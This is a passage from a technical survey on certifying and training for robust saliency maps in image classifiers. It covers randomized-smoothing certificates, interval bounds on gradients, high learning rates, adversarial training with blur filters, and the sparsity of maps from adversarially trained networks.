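The radius follows from the inequality above. On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, an even split of votes is at 0 and a certified pixel starts above $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Moving the image by less than $R$ lowers the pixel's value by less than $R/\sigma$, which equals $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, so the value stays above 0 and the majority can't flip. The majority can still fall below three quarters, in which case the method would abstain on the altered image. The theorem that Anani and colleagues use states that the label itself stays the same, which is slightly more than this argument supports.

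A hundred copies give only an estimate of the true share. To certify a single pixel with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, at least 89 of the 100 copies must agree. For the guarantee to hold for all 50,176 pixels at once, the simplest correction raises this to 96. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, no pixels were certified for any method. This was bound to happen, because when the true share is 0.95, all 100 copies agree with a probability of 0.6 per cent, which exceeds the allowed error rate of 0.1 per cent.

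The earlier detector, which outputs the larger of two warning signs, illustrates the effect of the choice of noise. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient ranks the first sign higher, but the ranking reverses at a distance of 0.0071 from that point. The table assumes enough copies to determine the shares exactly.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Copies that rank the first sign higher (%) | Result | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
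| 0.005 | 92 | Important | 0.0034 |
| 0.01 | 76 | Important | 0.0067 |
| 0.15 | 52 | Abstain | – |

More noise gives a larger certified radius, but only for features whose rank is stable under the noise. The abstention is informative here because the ranking depends on a tiny difference.

#### How much the radius covers

The certified radius is a Euclidean distance over the whole image, so it covers smaller changes than it may seem to. If the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows an attacker to change about 650 of them by one brightness level. The 0.03 that Levine and colleagues used on ImageNet allows about 60 such changes. Ghorbani and colleagues changed every value by up to 8 levels, which is a distance of up to 12. Even the 2 levels in the attack by Repetto and colleagues can add up to a distance of 3, so the certificates, though sound, don't cover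 these published attacks.

Anani and colleagues also tried radii of 0.17 and 0.22 by adding more noise, and most methods then had fewer certified pixels. Within any of these radii, the guarantee holds even if the model assigns the altered image a different class, so a certified map may stay the same while the prediction changes. This guarantee is stricter than the working definition of consistency.

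#### Which methods earned certificates

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16), using 100 pictures that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. They computed each attribution for both the input pixels and the network's final spatial layer, whose coarse map they enlarged to the size of the picture.

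For input pixels on ResNet-18, the certified share was about zero for the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It was much higher for layer-wise relevance propagation and highest for RISE. RISE covers the picture with random masks and records how the output responds, so it needs no gradients. But with 6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies, one certified map takes 600,000 passes through the network.

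At the final layer, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certified shares on the convolutional networks because their maps there were an almost constant grid pattern. Anani and colleagues revealed this with a localisation test. They joined four pictures of different classes into one, explained one class, and measured what share of the pixels certified as important lay in the right picture. The two methods did about as well as guessing, which gives 25 per cent, while RISE, Occlusion and Grad-CAM did well. At the input, relevance propagation, RISE and Occlusion were nearly perfect when only the top 10 per cent of pixels counted as important.

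The certified share can also mislead when $K$ is small. With $K=5$, a method that ranks pixels at random labels each one unimportant in 95 per cent of copies, well above the threshold of 75 per cent. Given enough copies, every pixel would be certified as unimportant. The certified shares of important and unimportant pixels should therefore be reported separately, as Anani and colleagues do in their charts.

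Anani and colleagues also ran a deletion test on ResNet-18, removing the pixels certified as important. At the input, the class probability fell most steeply when they deleted the pixels certified for relevance propagation and RISE. This comparison favours methods with many certified pixels, because the test deletes more of the picture for them. At the final layer, the class probability also fell steeply for the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, even though their localisation was random. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network wherever the evidence lies, a weakness of deletion tests already seen with random-noise explanations.

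The certificate covers only changes to the input, so it does not protect against a company that retrains its model. A network from Heo and colleagues whose maps always highlight the picture frame would probably receive an excellent certificate, because the frame would still rank highest in nearly every noisy copy of the input.

### Bounds on the gradient itself

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) certify the plain gradient of the network in use, without random noise. They replace each input value with a range, such as $x_i \pm \epsilon$, and carry the ranges forward through every layer and then back through the gradient computation. This gives each score a range that contains every value an attacker could produce. The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

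For the two warning signs, the detector computes $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At (1.00, 0.99) with $\epsilon=0.004$, the difference $x_1-x_2$ stays positive, between 0.002 and 0.018, so the gradient is (1, 0) for every allowed input. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the difference ranges from −0.01 to 0.03, so the ReLU may be on or off, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The ranges widen from layer to layer in a deep network, and they gave no useful guarantees for normally trained networks. Wicker and colleagues therefore added the total width of the ranges to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region, so it pushes the network to be linear around each training example. At the extreme, the whole network becomes a linear classifier. Its gradient is perfectly consistent and correct, but the network may no longer be able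 to perform its task.

On MNIST, test accuracy fell by 2 per cent for every 0.01 added to $\epsilon$ in training. On two sets of small medical images, it fell by 5 per cent for skin conditions and 3 per cent for pneumonia. The certificates for the medical images covered a change of 0.025 to every pixel value, or about 6 brightness levels, which is much more per pixel than noise-based certificates cover. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the MNIST networks had two to four layers. For one small MNIST network, Wicker and colleagues proved that no possible image could produce any of 20 chosen maps with a bright square near a corner, but the map could still change in other ways.

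Wicker and colleagues' method also covers changes to the model. In the medical tests, some certificates held for any change of up to 2.5 per cent in each weight. This partly protects against an attacker who retrains the network, though they acknowledge that some classifier outside the certified range can always corrupt the gradient.

To see whether the steadier gradients were informative, they altered the labels in financial data to make models discriminate, then measured what share of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature. With certified training, that share rose much more clearly as the bias increased. This is the closest they came to testing correctness, and the result is encouraging, but a nearly linear network might also rely more heavily on the sensitive feature, so a larger share isn't necessarily more accurate.

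### A larger learning rate instead of a penalty

Curvature makes gradients easy to attack, but penalising it directly takes a lot of computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, get a similar effect by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Training with large steps can therefore settle only where the loss is fairly flat.

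This flatness concerns changes to the weights, but an attacker changes the input. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a small change in either has a similar effect on the rest of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that lower curvature with respect to the weights implies lower curvature with respect to the input under certain assumptions, including that training has nearly converged.

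They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Their sensitivity measure is roughly the largest distance an attack could create between two gradients scaled to length 1. A value of 0.61 means the gradient turned by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy (%) | ViT sensitivity | Extra computation |
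|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 | – |
| High learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 | None |
| Curvature penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 | About 4 times slower |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 | Second backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | 66 | 0.10 | Second backward pass |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 | None |
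| Smooth activation added afterwards | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 | None |

(Sharpness-aware minimisation trains against small worst-case changes to the weights.)

The high learning rate gave almost the best accuracy and nearly the lowest sensitivity without extra computation. The transformer's sensitivity had little room to improve because its gradients were already fairly steady. The attack on the gradients took only ten steps, so a longer search might find larger changes.

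The last row shows the risk of aiming for steadiness. The steadiest explanations came from a ResNet-50 with 10 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed only the explanation and kept the original network for predictions, which hides this problem from the user. At the setting in the table, the explanation would describe a function that can't classify. Mehrpanah and colleagues included accuracy to catch such cases, along with training time and design constraints, but none of these measures whether an explanation is correct.

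#### Why attention maps don't benefit

Many users explain transformers with attention maps, which show how strongly the network draws on each patch of an image. A high learning rate often failed to stabilize these maps and could make them less stable. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, and how far they can move depends on how uneven they can become. With two patches and weights no more uneven than 0.6 and 0.4, they can move a distance of at most 0.28. If all the attention can go to one patch, the limit is 1.41. High learning rates made attention more concentrated, so an attack could move the weights farther.

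When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a form whose weights need not add up to 1, the high learning rate helped again, but the benefit depended strongly on the activation function. Developers also can't reuse the weights of existing transformers with the new attention, so they would have to train from scratch.

### Adversarial training and smoother features

Adversarial training teaches a network on inputs altered to fool it. It protects the prediction, but its effect on explanations is less certain. In the table above, it cut the sensitivity of ResNet-50 by about two thirds. Levine and colleagues found almost no benefit on MNIST, where an adversarially trained network under attack kept 58.5 per cent of its top quarter of pixels, compared with 57.3 per cent for an ordinary one. These results come from different datasets and networks. They also use different measures,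 which can disagree because a slight turn in the gradient can still change the ranking of its pixels. Levine and colleagues raised the share of pixels kept to above 80 per cent by training against attacks on the explanation itself, though without a certificate.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined ordinary adversarial training with a filter inside the network. After the first block of layers, the filter blurs each feature map slightly, and the network adds a learned mixture of the blurred maps to the originals. The table gives results for the plain gradient. The Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are on a few pixels. ROAD is a deletion test that replaces deleted pixels with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels, and higher ROAD values suggest a more correct explanation.

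| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Output instability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
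| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Correctness, as measured by ROAD, stayed about the same or improved for the gradient. For Integrated Gradients, it rose on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. These scores come from different networks, and a network that reacts more strongly to missing pixels can score higher even if its explanations are no better. The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret, and it was almost 30 percentage points on Imagenette.

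Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the input and found that both kinds of adversarial training kept the maps more similar, and that the filter helped further. They did not test the maps against an attacker who targets the explanation.

Output instability is the relative change in the explanation divided by the change in the logits. Adversarial training increased it, and the filter undid only part of the increase, so it stayed higher than under ordinary training in all six comparisons in the main results. (A later table gives a lower figure for one of the six, which would reverse that comparison.) Part of the increase may come from how the measure is defined. Suppose the explanation changes by 0.2 while the logits change by 0.1, a ratio of 2. If training reduces these changes to 0.1 and 0.02, the explanation is steadier but the ratio rises to 5. This effect is likely because adversarial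 training aims to make the outputs change less.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, without telling them which network each map came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the filter. The more trusted networks had cleaner maps but were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

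#### Why the maps become sparse

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains why adversarial training produces cleaner maps. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the score of a linear model with weights $w$ can fall by as much as $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is known to set many weights to exactly zero.

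Suppose two features both indicate the class, the first with a strength of 1 and the second with 0.8. Two sets of weights give the same total signal of 1:

| Weights | Loss to an attacker with a limit per feature | Loss to an attacker with a limit on Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $1.00\,\epsilon$ | $1.00\,\epsilon$ |
| (0.61, 0.49) | $1.10\,\epsilon$ | $0.78\,\epsilon$ |

Training against the per-feature attacker favours the first model, which ignores a useful feature, while training against the Euclidean attacker favours spreading the weight over both features.

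Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training of two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the amount of data and the network's width grow and the attacker's limit shrinks, training selects an optimal classifier that balances a small average sum of absolute gradients against low complexity. The proof covers a variant of training that matches the usual procedure only for certain loss functions.

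Experiments on larger networks agree with the theory. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel only slightly was about as accurate as an ordinary one but had smaller and sparser gradients. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The number of scores below a fixed threshold can rise because gradients are sparser or just because they are smaller, but a second measure of sparsity that ignores overall size also rose. As the example with two features would suggest, this second measure did not rise after training against a Euclidean attacker.

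Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity, not correctness or stability under attack. Their theory suggests that a map from such a network may be sparse because the network has learned to use fewer features, in which case the map is correct about that network. The missing features may still carry information, and an ordinary network trained on the same data may still use them.
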